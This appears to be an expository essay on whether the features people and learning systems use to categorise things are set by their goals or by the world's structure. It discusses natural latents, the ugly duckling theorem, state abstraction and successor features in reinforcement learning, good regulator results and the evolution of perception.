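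Barrett and Miller argue that the brain's main job is to anticipate what the body will need and prepare for it, a process they call allostasis. In their theory, a goal is therefore a future state of the body that the brain predicts. They say that the defining features of the category "cat" change with whether someone wants a pet, a mouser or an animal to admire at the zoo, and that in each case the brain also has to prepare the body for what the person will do.

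Barrett and her colleagues have stronger evidence that bodily signals reach sensory areas than that every category begins with bodily needs. They call their limbic starting point a hypothesis, and they call for experiments in which researchers record from limbic areas and measure the body's internal responses. They also ask whether a computer model could test their account against the traditional ones. Barrett told Quanta Magazine, for *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World*, that they could easily have chosen another starting point, since signals flow continuously in both directions. That makes it harder to say what result would show that categories do not start in the limbic cortex.

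The other neuroscientists Quanta Magazine interviewed viewed the framework favourably. Luiz Pessoa called it "a fresh perspective on categorization" and thought the role of the body's energy needs was important to pursue. Timothy Buschman agreed that people categorize things to support whatever they are doing. Sandra Reinert, who has studied categorization in rodents, found it intuitive that an animal's internal state would change the rules it uses. None of them reported a test of the theory. According to Nautilus, psychologists still debate Barrett's theory of emotion, which has a lot in common with this one.

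### Does feedback create features or select them?

The number of feedback connections in the brain does not show whether they create new features, because the brain could use a great many connections just to adjust the features it already has. Similarly, a sound engineer at a concert may have hundreds of controls for a dozen musicians, and can use them to make any instrument louder or remove it, but not to add an instrument that nobody is playing.

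Several of Barrett and Miller's examples fit this description. Quanta Magazine illustrates their theory with a bruised, overripe apple, which is welcome food to someone exhausted and hungry but a poor piece of fruit to someone who has just eaten. The hungry person may still see the bruise, and the other person knows that the apple is edible. Their needs may affect only how much each feature counts. In their theory, the brain assembles even temporary categories from remembered summaries such as "threat" and "reward". People could build a category afresh each time, as Casasanto and Lupyan also suppose they do, and still build it from stored material.

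Researchers would need to find an effect that outlasts the goal to show that goals had changed the features, as in the stricter test suggested for Chin-Parker's boards. If two groups trained on different categories perceived the objects the same way once neither set of categories mattered, feedback had only led people to select features for the earlier task. Goldstone's experiment with squares came close to such a test and found a difference in how finely people could discriminate along dimensions they all had.

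Barrett and Miller's theory challenges the prediction claim more than the sharing claim. "Threat" and "reward" describe how things affect a creature's bodily needs, so a learner without such needs might have no reason to acquire these features. But people have much the same bodily needs, so the removal man and the burglar could still share features that depend on those needs.

Selection itself can also have lasting effects. Barrett and Miller stress that the brain loses information when it compresses, so it has to infer the missing details later. Suppose the removal man sees a signature on a painting but does not take it in because he is thinking about the stairs. His eyes and visual cortex may have registered it as well as the burglar's did, but if someone asks him about it that evening, he can only guess. If he never takes in signatures, he cannot learn which ones matter.

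## Does the world pick out one set of features whatever the goal?

The removal man could learn to read the signatures on paintings, but he could also learn how many brushstrokes each painting has, or whether its width in centimetres is a prime number. Nobody learns every such feature, so something must determine which ones people learn. According to the prediction claim, the structure of the world is enough to determine this. On the rival view, goals also play a part.

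### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, Satosi Watanabe showed that a learner without goals can group similar things together and keep the features they share only if some features already count for more than others. His result is called the "ugly duckling theorem", after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that without such differences in weight, a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

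Suppose that things differ only in whether they have wings and whether they are valuable. There are then four kinds of thing: winged and valuable (a trained falcon), winged and worthless (a pigeon), wingless and valuable (a gold watch), and wingless and worthless (a bent spoon). A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a thing, and each predicate picks out the set of kinds it is true of. Each kind can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates, including one that is true of everything and one that is true of nothing.

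Any two kinds share exactly four predicates. A predicate that applies to both may or may not apply to each of the other two kinds, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities.

| Pair | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Falcon and pigeon | winged; winged or valuable; winged or worthless; anything at all |
| Falcon and watch | valuable; winged or valuable; wingless or valuable; anything at all |
| Falcon and spoon | both winged and valuable, or neither; winged or worthless; wingless or valuable; anything at all |

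With n kinds of thing, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ possible predicates. So if all predicates count equally, a falcon is no more like a pigeon than like a spoon.

Which predicates look simple depends on which ones we start with. If we start with "winged" and "valuable", then "winged" seems a real feature and "both winged and valuable, or neither" seems a contrivance. Someone else might start with "winged" and "matched", where "matched" means "both winged and valuable, or neither". They would have to define "valuable" as "both winged and matched, or neither", and for them the falcon and the watch would have no simple feature in common. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one starting list to the other.

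A longer list of features does not help either. In Murphy and Medin's example, a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on, so we can list as many shared properties as we like.

Some features must therefore be privileged, but the theorem doesn't establish what privileges them, which could be the learner's senses, its goals or the world itself. The theorem also leaves out probability. In it, the falcon and the spoon are just two possible kinds of thing, regardless of how often anyone comes across them or what a person can learn about one thing by looking at another. Anyone who thinks the world selects the features will want to use that information.

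### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain its observations. *Natural Latents* proposes two conditions under which a latent does not depend on which learner uses it.

Suppose a shop sells eggs from two farms. One farm's eggs are all brown and the other's are all white, while sizes vary at random on both. Each farm packs its own boxes. A customer is equally likely to get a box from either farm, and takes two eggs from it. Each egg has a .5 chance of being brown. The chance that both are brown is also .5, rather than the .25 we would expect if their colors were independent.

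The farm explains this connection. Once the customer knows which farm packed the box, looking at one egg gives no further help in predicting the other. This is the mediation condition. If X₁ and X₂ are the two observations and Λ is the latent,

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The customer can also work out the farm from either egg alone. This is the redundancy condition, and it requires functions f₁ and f₂ such that

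Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Other variables may satisfy only one.

| Variable | Does it explain the connection between the eggs? | Can you get it from either egg? |
|---|---|---|
| Which farm packed the box | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and size of the first egg | Yes | No |
| The fact that both are eggs | No | Yes |

The conditions are a promising answer to Watanabe because they involve only probabilities. If someone described the eggs with strange words like "winged" and "matched", the farm would still pass both tests, as long as each new description contained the same information as the old one.

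The main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable is the farm. Bob, who has never heard of farms, predicts the second egg from everything he knows about the first. Alice's variable is still a function of Bob's, because anyone who knows the first egg's colour can tell which farm it came from. *Natural Latents* proves that the same holds for any variable Bob might use, provided it fully explains the connection between the two observations.

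The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Once we fix the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing the value of Bob's variable also fixes the value of Alice's latent.

Conversely, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's only if hers is a natural latent. Bob might use the first egg itself as his variable, or the second, so hers must be recoverable from either egg alone. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each variable determines the other, so they contain the same information.

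Real cases are rarely exact, but the theorem also covers approximations. In an example from the paper, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the two batches nearly always give the same result. On average, seeing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the other, compared with 1 bit without seeing it. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side wins.

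### What the theorem leaves out

Natural latents do not always exist. Suppose the farms were less uniform, with brown eggs making up 80% of one farm's eggs and 20% of the other's. The colors of the two eggs would still be correlated, since both would be brown 34% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. But neither egg would reveal the farm with certainty or near certainty, and no other variable would satisfy both conditions.

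But if the customer compared two boxes of a hundred eggs from the same farm, either box would almost certainly be enough to identify the farm, which would then be very close to a natural latent again. *Natural Latents* makes a similar point about a die, whose bias is a better natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls than across 1,000 individual rolls. So whether a variable is natural depends on how the learner divides up the observations. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on this division into X₁ and X₂.

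The theorem also assumes that the learners make the same predictions. Suppose a baker cares only about the size of eggs and never notices their colour. The sizes of the two eggs are unrelated, so the baker has no connection to explain and doesn't need the concept of the farm. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the baker to have that concept, even though the baker isn't wrong about the farm. This matters for the sharing claim because learners with different goals may differ in what they predict.

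Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees less than a shared feature. Bob could have worked out the farm but may never have done so, like the angler who could infer what eats young pike but had never thought about it. *Natural Latents* gives reasons to expect more. A natural latent contains the least information needed to explain the connection between the parts, so it should suit a learner that can store or transmit only a little. It also contains everything that each part reveals separately, which should suit a learner that has to cope with missing observations. These expectations about learners are plausible, but the paper does not prove them.

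The world also contains far too many regularities for one learner to keep track of, so the conditions for a natural latent may determine which variables are worth considering without determining which ones a learner will acquire. For example, any two copies of an old railway timetable have a natural latent that hardly anyone has a reason to learn, which is the text they have in common. You can read this text from either copy, and once you know it, smudges on one copy don't help you predict smudges on the other.

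Some of the features that matter in everyday categories seem to meet the conditions. The typical genome of a tree species, for example, accounts for most of what the trees have in common, and biologists could estimate it from any moderately sized sample of them. People could tell that oaks had something of this kind in common long before anyone could read a genome. This helps explain why botanists and landscapers agree about oaks.

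It is harder to say whether goal-derived categories could rest on natural latents. No part of a grandmother's ring reveals that her family would want to save it from a fire, but an outsider could learn that it was precious from any one of the insurance policy, the locked drawer or the will. So "precious to this family" might be roughly a natural latent of the family's behaviour, though not of the metal. A burglar could learn this feature without caring about the grandmother, so it would depend on the family's goals but not on the burglar's.

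Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has a similar aim. *Condensation*, a review of it, describes both theories as attempts to explain how to posit latent variables. It says that condensation concerns how to sort information into pieces so that a learner can answer a typical question by looking up only a few, whereas Claude Shannon's information theory deals with encoding information when you have to encode all of it.

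Suppose the owner of a holiday cottage leaves notes for guests, who may ask whether the beach road is open and whether the cellar is dry. Both answers depend on whether the river has flooded. If the owner writes a complete note for each question, the information about the river has to be written twice. If the owner squeezes everything into one dense page, guests have to decipher all of it to find out about the cellar. A separate note about the river avoids both problems, and the river's level then works like a latent. The notes would presumably be different if guests only asked about the wine list, so a learner's goals could still affect its latents by affecting which questions it expects.

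### Pressure and the position of one particle

A gas is a clearer test of whether goals matter. According to *Natural Latents*, temperature is approximately a natural latent of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Any fair-sized chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of another, unless the two are very close together.

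The same idea applies across time. Collisions soon scramble the particles' positions and speeds, but the pressure, volume and temperature stay the same. These three quantities therefore contain almost all the information that measurements made now can give about the state of the gas an hour later.

An engineer who wants to know whether a tank will burst can use the pressure of the gas inside. An objector might say that pressure is natural for the engineer but not for someone who cares only about where one particular particle will be in an hour, because the two care about different aspects of the gas. A defender of natural latents can reply that pressure, volume and temperature are an adequate summary for both of them. The particle's position is part of the later state of the gas, and these quantities already contain whatever ordinary measurements can reveal about that state.

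Both are right, but about different things. Let Y be the event that the particle is in the left half of a symmetrical tank in an hour. Then, to a very good approximation,

P(Y | everything measured now) = P(Y | pressure, volume, temperature) = P(Y) = .5

The first equality supports the defender, because it means that someone can keep only the summary and lose nothing. The second supports the objector, because it means that they can discard the summary too and still lose nothing. The pressure is an adequate summary for someone who cares about the particle, but it is no more useful to them than having no summary at all.

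The objector might suggest that this person track the particle's present position instead, which would be a different feature, not just a coarser version of the same ones. But they can track only what their instruments can distinguish. Each collision magnifies any error in the measurement, so unless the measurement was extremely precise, it will soon be useless for predicting where the particle is. With ordinary instruments, they can choose only how much more information to discard. In this example, then, the goal affects how coarse a description they keep, and the world and the instruments determine the rest.

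The reference to instruments is an important concession, because it makes natural latents depend on what an observer can detect. A creature with extremely precise senses could follow the particle for longer, and pressure, volume and temperature would leave out information it could use. What an observer can detect may in turn depend on goals, since people choose which instruments to build, and evolution has presumably given animals senses that suit their needs. A firefighter, for example, uses a thermal camera to find people in smoke.

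But instruments also make observers more alike. People cannot see infrared light, but a thermal camera lets them learn about it almost as if they could. If two very different creatures kept building instruments, perhaps because neither knew in advance what it would need to know, they might end up able to distinguish much the same things. Neither the egg example nor the gas example shows how far this convergence would go.

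Pressure may seem natural simply because it is useful for so many purposes. Knowing it helps to predict whether a tank will burst, a lid will lift or a diver's ears will hurt. By contrast, if someone defined a country's "centre" as a point with half the population on either side, they could know its exact position without being able to predict much else.

But "so many purposes" makes sense only given a way of counting purposes. In the example with the falcon and the spoon, each of the sixteen predicates gives a yes-or-no question. If you know only whether a thing is winged, you can answer four of them for certain: whether it is winged, wingless, anything at all or nothing. You can also answer four if you know only whether it is valuable, or only whether it is "matched". No feature is more widely useful than the others unless some questions matter more. The same is true of the gas, since anyone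 can invent as many variables as they like that depend on the particle's position and have nothing to do with pressure. Anyone who defines a natural feature as one that is useful for many variables has therefore already assumed which variables count.

The two conditions on natural latents partly avoid this circle, because they depend on what information one part of the world carries about another, not on a count of purposes. In a gas, very little information survives the collisions, and physics determines what does. But someone still has to choose the parts, and the particle's position can look important again if the two parts are the gas now and the gas a billionth of a second later.

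### Different theories for different goals

Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, argues that even scientists, who have better instruments than most people and more freedom to follow the evidence, need not converge on a single set of variables. Which theory of a subject is best depends partly on what scientists want from it, and the best theories for two respectable scientific goals may imply incompatible accounts of what exists. He thinks this follows from the fact that nobody can observe the world's objects directly, and does not depend on scientists having limited minds or on their moral and political values.

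One of Danks's two case studies uses simulated causal systems, in which a researcher builds variables from raw data to predict some outcome. The variables that best predict the outcome from observations may differ from those that best predict the effects of an intervention. In an analysis by Stephen Fancsali that Danks uses, this conflict did not depend on which aspect of the outcome the researcher wanted to predict, such as its size after the intervention or how much it had changed. The other case study is about how scientists should divide the ocean into regions.

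A simpler example shows how the two kinds of prediction can require different features. Suppose a gardener records how much a plant's leaves droop and how dry its soil is. Drooping leaves may be the better sign that the plant will die, because thirst, disease and cold can all cause them. But propping up the leaves will not save the plant, whereas watering the soil might. The gardener therefore needs to measure the soil to save the plants, but could do without that measurement if the only goal were to forecast which ones will die.

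In this example, the goal changes more than the coarseness of the description, since neither dryness nor drooping is a rougher version of the other. But both measurements were in the gardener's notebook from the start, so the example is consistent with the expressibility claim. Even in Danks's simulations, the researcher builds both sets of variables from the same raw data.

It is more of a problem for the prediction claim, because both goals are predictive. A learner with a perfect answer to "What will happen if I see this?" may have no answer to "What will happen if I do this?" The theorem about Alice and Bob does not remove the difficulty, because it requires them to agree only about how probable their observations are. Two gardeners could agree perfectly about how often drooping plants die and still disagree about whether water would help. So before we can say that features depend on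 prediction rather than on goals, we have to say which predictions we mean.

A defender of a single set of features could combine all the goals of science into one score and choose the theory that scores best overall. Danks considers this possible but knows of no concrete proposal, and he expects the right balance of goals to vary by subject. Corter and Gluck's measure of category utility had a similar problem, since it could include goals only by giving features weights that came from outside the measure. The defender could also keep both sets of variables. This would add only one column for the gardener, but a learner with limited memory might not have room for both sets.

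Danks draws a conclusion about what exists, which is bolder than a claim about which features people learn. In *The Ontology of Causation*, Dong suggests reading Danks in the tradition of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap distinguished questions asked within a framework of terms and rules, such as whether there is a desk in the room, from the question of whether to adopt the framework at all. The facts settle whether there is a desk, but talking in terms of desks is a practical decision that depends on how useful such talk is. Dong applies this to causes and thinks that intelligent beings with different interests or abilities might prefer different causal vocabularies, or do without causes altogether. Nobody has met such beings, so this is a possibility rather than evidence, but it shows that two learners could disagree about which variables to use without either being wrong about the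 facts.

### Letting a utility function choose the variables

*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) gives a more exact account of how a goal could select variables. It starts from a method that Chalupka and colleagues designed for turning detailed data into broader causal variables. The method recovered large weather patterns such as El Niño from wind speeds and sea temperatures in part of the Pacific.

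The method uses only probabilities. It groups two values of a cause if bringing about either one would give every effect the same probability. It groups two effects if they are as probable as each other whichever value of the cause someone brings about. It uses no goal, so it is close to what someone who accepts the prediction claim would recommend.

Kinney and Watson think the results can be absurd, and they illustrate this with invented figures for smoking and age at death. The last column of the table gives the expected utility of each option for an imaginary person who enjoys smoking, particularly Marlboros, but would much rather not die young. To calculate an option's expected utility, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

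| What the person smokes | Dies under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | .026 | .25 | .698 | .026 | 1,772 |
| Another brand | .024 | .25 | .702 | .024 | 1,729 |
| Nothing | .001 | .05 | .948 | .001 | 1,947 |

The original method keeps Marlboro separate from other brands because the probabilities in the first two rows differ very slightly. It also groups dying before 50 with living past 90 because the two outcomes happen to be equally likely in every row, although few people would consider them the same outcome.

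Kinney and Watson's alternative accounts for the person's utilities. It groups two outcomes only if the person would value them equally whatever they smoked, so dying young and living past 90 stay in separate groups. It groups two options if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. Since smoking nothing has the highest expected utility, Marlboro and the other brands fall into one group, as things not to do.

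By design, this leaves at most two groups of options, the best and all the rest. That is enough for someone who will choose once and can have whatever they choose, and the original method kept more detail than this person needs. But the new method discards nearly everything that would matter if their circumstances changed. A habit that killed nearly everyone by the age of thirty would be in the same group as the two kinds of smoking, and a person who could not give up cigarettes could not tell which of the remaining options was least bad.

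Neither method creates a feature that was not already in the data. Both start with the same three options and four age ranges, and utility affects only which of them to merge. With the gas, goals changed only the coarseness of the description, but here they can also change which options are grouped together. Suppose a marketing manager at the company that makes Marlboros cares only about whether people buy them. By Kinney and Watson's rule, the manager should group the other brands with not smoking.

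| Whose goal | Groups |
|---|---|
| The person who wants to live long | Marlboro and other brands / nothing |
| The marketing manager | Marlboro / other brands and nothing |

Neither division is a coarser version of the other. Someone who kept the original three options could produce both, as we would expect if the building-block claim were true. But if each learner kept only their own two groups, they would end up with different features despite starting with the same ones. The manager could not tell from "does not smoke Marlboros" whether someone smoked, and the other person could not tell from "smokes" which brand it was.

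## Why would a learner keep features that its present goal does not need?

Learning features takes effort and keeping them takes memory, so a learner that has more features than it needs now must benefit from the extra ones. The benefit depends mostly on what the learner may have to do later.

### Two goals and three features

Suppose the removal man has eight things to load. Each is heavy or light, fragile or sturdy, and boxed or loose, with one thing for each combination. He has to know which things need two people (the heavy ones) and which need a blanket (the fragile, loose ones). For both purposes, he needs only four groups, since each thing is either heavy or light and either needs a blanket or doesn't.

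| Group | Things in it |
|---|---|
| Two people, blanket | The heavy, fragile, loose one |
| One person, blanket | The light, fragile, loose one |
| Two people, no blanket | The other three heavy things |
| One person, no blanket | The other three light things |

The removal man needs all four groups, since any two of them call for different treatment. But you can't tell from the four groups that there were three features to begin with. He could have learned "needs a blanket" as a single feature, seeing it as directly as other people see red, without ever noticing fragility and boxes separately.

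The claim that goal-derived categories can be expressed with a stock of features is trivially true unless the stock is fixed in advance, because it could always include one feature for each goal. Even if a stock covers every category a learner has used so far, that is little reason to think that it will cover the next one or that another learner has the same stock.

Now an insurer asks which of the eight things are fragile, whether or not they are boxed. A learner with all three features can answer immediately. A learner that merged two of them knows that the things needing blankets are fragile. Two of the other six are also fragile, but it can't tell which. Its best guess is that all six are sturdy, so it gets two of the eight wrong.

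The learner has to make finer distinctions to answer the insurer's question, but the question still doesn't determine which features it uses. A goal determines which things a learner must be able to tell apart, and usually more than one set of features is enough to do that.

### How much does one goal need?

Researchers have studied this problem more generally in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, or state. Treating a group of states as one is called state abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman put the main kinds of abstraction in order in 2006, and their later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarizes them. The table lists them from finest to coarsest. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

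| What the grouping preserves | In other words |
|---|---|
| The model | The reward for each action and the chances of what happens next |
| The value of every action under every policy | How well things would go from here, however the program behaved |
| The value of every action under the best policy | How good each action is if the program acts perfectly afterwards |
| The best action and its value | What to do, and how well it will turn out |
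| The best action | What to do |

The first kind depends on the goal even though it preserves how the world works, because it also has to preserve the rewards. It keeps only the differences between states that affect rewards, immediately or later. If every action in every state earned the same reward, all the states could go into one group.

The last kind of abstraction keeps the least information, because it preserves only the best action. Walsh and colleagues report that standard planning methods can end up with a bad policy when they use it. To see why, suppose two roads lead out of a village, and each comes to a crossroads where the right thing to do is go straight on. One crossroads is five minutes from home and the other is forty. A map that merged the crossroads because the best action is the same at both would no longer show which road to take out of the village.

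Their example is a small grid world whose four variables are the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The program can change the colour, but it never benefits from doing so, and each change carries a penalty that depends on the current colour.

| What the grouping preserves | Variables it needs |
|---|---|
| The value of every action under the best policy | X, Y and colour |
| The best action and its value | X and Y |
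| The best action | X |

A program that already had the best policy could follow it using only X, but it would also need Y to work out the policy in the first place. So an observer who judged from behaviour alone could easily miss some of the features the goal requires.

Prediction has a similar effect. Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh (2008) point out in *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models* that an agent that wants to predict only certain features of what it observes will generally have to make finer distinctions than those that interest it. Someone who cares only about whether it will rain tomorrow has a reason to notice the clouds and the wind today. A sailor may notice the same clouds because they help predict the waves. Learners with different goals can therefore share features when the things they care about have common causes, even if neither is preparing for a change of goal.

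Walsh and colleagues also propose a way to decide which variables to keep for future tasks. Their program solves a sample of tasks and keeps every variable that mattered in at least one. Applied to the removal man's two original goals, this rule would keep heaviness, fragility and boxes, since the last two both affect whether something needs a blanket. The program would then be ready for the insurer, unlike the learner that faced the same goals but merged fragility and boxes. The program does better because someone gave it the three variables separately at the start, which is what the building-block claim assumes about people.

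Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that the variables the rule keeps may still not be sufficient if the sample of tasks is small or the new task is rare.

### Goals as weights

Another approach is to represent every goal as a set of weights on the same features. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for a step is

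r = w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ

where φ₁ to φₙ are features of what happens in that step and the weights w₁ to wₙ represent the goal. The successor features of an action, ψ₁ to ψₙ, are the total amounts of each feature that the program expects to collect if it takes the action and then follows a particular policy, with later amounts counting for less. The value of the action under that policy is then w₁ψ₁ + … + wₙψₙ, so a program that has learned the totals can evaluate the action for a new goal just by changing the weights.

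Barreto and colleagues mention hunger and thirst as an example. In an illustration with invented numbers, hunger gives food a weight of 3 and water a weight of 1, and thirst reverses them. An animal might expect the following from two paths.

| Path | Food expected | Water expected | Value when hungry | Value when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| Right | 2 | 5 | 11 | 17 |

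A hungry animal should go left and a thirsty one right, and neither has to learn anything new about the paths. Barsalou's account of typicality has the same structure.

But if the day turns hot and the animal wants shade, the table is no use, because no weights on food and water add up to shade. The table also fails for some goals that involve only food and water. Suppose the animal wants a spot where it can both eat and drink. A spot with food alone is worth nothing to it, so the weight on food must be zero, and the weight on water must be zero for the same reason. But then a spot with both would also be worth nothing, so no weighted sum of food and water can represent this goal, even though it is easy to define with the word "and".

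The program could solve both problems by adding features, one for shade and one for food and water together. Barreto and colleagues say that their formula is "not restrictive" because anything can count as a feature, even the reward itself. That is correct, but "needs a blanket" was added to the removal man's stock of features in the same way, and being able to add features like this is no evidence that different goals share features.

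They also prove a limit on how badly the program can do at first with a new goal. It estimates how well each of its old policies would serve the new goal, and at each step takes the action that looks best under any of them. If its estimates are exact, the value it loses compared with the best policy is at most

2·φₘₐₓ·d / (1 − γ)

where d is the distance between the new goal's weights and the nearest ones it has already learned, φₘₐₓ is the largest size the features can have, and γ, which is less than 1, measures how much later rewards count. The limit makes precise the idea that experience with similar goals helps, but it applies only to goals that are weighted sums of the features. It gives no assurance about shade.

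In one experiment, programs moved through four rooms, picking up three kinds of object on the way to an exit. The rewards for each kind changed across 250 tasks. Programs that used successor features collected more than twice as much reward as a method that reused old policies in another way, and that method collected about twice as much as ordinary learning. Some of the programs learned their successor features from the first 20 tasks, and these seemed to reach good performance sooner than the one that was given perfect features. So a designer need not supply the features. But the tasks used to learn them resembled the later ones, since all 250 involved the same three kinds of object.

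The second experiment is weaker evidence for a general stock of features. A simulated robot arm learned to reach four targets and also improved at reaching eight others that it had never practised. But its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the researchers had already supplied a feature for each future goal.

Even when the features are fixed, what the program stores depends on the goals it pursued earlier. Its successor features describe what will happen if it follows a particular policy, and it learned its policies by pursuing those goals. Similarly, an animal that had only ever been hungry might know a lot about the routes that lead to food and little about what lies along other routes.

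### Learning the goal late

People often cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth argues that the theorem proves much less. For example, a device that only passed on its input could count as a "model" under Conant and Ashby's definition. Wentworth then looks for conditions that would force an agent to build a model.

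The most important condition is that the agent learns its goal late. In his set-up, the agent receives some data and decides what to keep in memory. It then receives further information that determines its goal, and it has to act using only that information and its memory.

Suppose a removal man looks round a house on Monday but doesn't find out until Tuesday whether the customer wants him to load things, wrap them or list them for the insurer. If he had known on Monday that he only had to load them, he could have noted which were heavy and ignored everything else. Because he didn't know, he has to write down anything he might need for any of the three jobs.

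In Wentworth's proof, S is the state of the system, X is the data the agent sees first, and M is what it keeps. If two values of X give the same probabilities for S, the agent should play every game the same way after either, so an agent with no memory to spare will not distinguish them. If two values give different probabilities, and the best play differs in at least one game that might come up, the agent must distinguish them to play that game well. If there is such a game for every pair of values that give different probabilities, M contains exactly the information in P(S | X), the probabilities for S given the data.

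This last requirement is hard to meet. Suppose the removal man thinks on Monday that a mirror is fragile with probability .7 and a lamp with probability .9. If he only has to decide whether to wrap them, he will wrap both and can forget the difference. He needs to remember it only if he might face a decision that comes out differently for the two, such as whether to buy insurance that is worth having when the probability is above .8. He would need to keep exact probabilities for everything only if every small difference could change some decision he might face. Commenters on the essay similarly argued that a learner can drop information about the system that never changes the best strategy, and that how much a neural network stores should depend on how varied its training tasks are.

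In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent plays perfectly. He measures the agent's regret, which is the share of the achievable success that it misses. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether each of two vases will break in transit. The probabilities of breaking are .9 and .1, but the agent's memory is the same for both vases. It must bet the same way on both, so it will win half the time on average. An agent that could tell them apart would win 90% of the time, so the first agent's regret is (.9 − .5)/.9, or about 44%. If a fifth of a test consists of bets like these, its regret on the whole test is at least about 9%. An agent that has lower regret than that must be able to tell the vases apart.

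In general, performing well forces an agent to keep only the distinctions that its tasks test. Nayebi also shows that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same range of tasks and keep no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must match up to relabelling. That supports the sharing claim for learners that face the same tasks, but not for a removal man and a burglar, unless their jobs test the same distinctions. Because the match is only up to relabelling, two agents whose memories match could still use different features to sort everything into the same groups.

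According to *General agents need world models*, an agent that observes its environment fully and performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of the environment. Nayebi's version of this result shows how a researcher could infer the model from the agent's choices. For every k from 0 to 100, the researcher has the agent bet on whether an action will have a certain outcome at most k times in a hundred attempts. If the agent starts betting on "at most k" when k reaches about 70, it is treating the outcome as about 70% likely.

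This supports the prediction claim, because the model emerges from success at goals. But the agent's goals involve bets on every action in every state, so it has to know about all of them. Nayebi notes that an agent with only one attempt at each action no longer needs an accurate model.

The late-goal argument also has less force when the learner can look again. The removal man need not remember whether the lamp was fragile if he can go back and check. Looking again works for facts about a particular lamp, but it helps less with features themselves. If he has never learned to tell a print from an original, a second look at the picture won't help. For a stock of features, the "data" in Wentworth's argument are years of experience, which nobody can repeat when a new goal turns up.

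### Perception and natural selection

The senses are an extreme case of preparing for goals in advance, because a creature inherits them before it has any particular goal. Natural selection favors senses that help the creature survive, and these may not be the accurate ones.

*Evolving Perceptual Categories* (O'Connor, 2014) studies this with a game in which a creature perceives the state of the world through a limited number of signals and responds to each signal with one action. The closer the action is to the ideal one for that state, the higher the payoff. Suppose apples range in ripeness from 0 to 10, all equally common, and the creature has two signals. It does best to use one signal for 0 to 5 and the other for 5 to 10, and to respond with the actions ideal for ripenesses of 2.5 and 7.5. The categories follow real similarity between apples, but only because similar actions work well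 for similar apples. O'Connor concludes that creatures evolve to group states in which similar actions lead to similar results, and that both strongly realist and strongly antirealist views of perception are too simple.

Things can be equally useful for a goal without being similar. Suppose pools of water have four equally common salt levels, from 0 to 3. A creature gets 10 points for drinking from a pool at level 1 or 2 and nothing at level 0 or 3, since it needs some salt but not too much. It also gets 10 points for laying eggs in a pool at level 2 or 3 and nothing at the other levels. Each time it drinks or lays eggs, it chooses between two pools. The table gives its average score with different senses.

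| What the creature can tell apart | Drinking | Laying eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Low salt (0, 1) from high salt (2, 3) | 5 | 7.5 |
| Good to drink (1, 2) from bad to drink (0, 3) | 7.5 | 5 |
| All four levels | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the creature only drinks, the second sense works better than the first, even though it groups the freshest pools with the saltiest. It works as well as a sense that distinguishes all four levels, and would work better if finer senses took any extra resources. Mark, Marion and Hoffman found similar results in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (2010), where perceptual strategies tuned to payoff could drive accurate ones to extinction in evolutionary games.

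In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke and colleagues (2022) object that such models give creatures a single measure of payoff, whereas real perception serves many goals. Someone may want a stick as kindling one day and as a weapon another. In their simulations, the difference between payoff-tuned and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

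A learner can benefit from keeping features that its present goal does not need if another of its goals needs them. In the pools example, suppose the creature drinks on a fraction p of occasions and lays eggs on the rest. The sense tuned to drinking then scores 5 + 2.5p on average. The sense that distinguishes all four levels scores 7.5 minus a penalty for having that sense, so it does better if the penalty is less than 2.5(1 − p). That limit is 1.25 points when the two activities are equally common and 0.25 when the creature drinks 90% of the time.

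The creature could also have two senses, one for pools that are good to drink and one for pools that are good for eggs. Salt level 0 is good for neither, level 1 only for drinking, level 2 for both and level 3 only for eggs. Together, the two senses identify the exact salt level, even though each is tuned to a payoff. With enough different goals, a creature can have accurate information about the world even if all its features depend on its goals. That fits the prediction claim only if the claim is about information rather than features.

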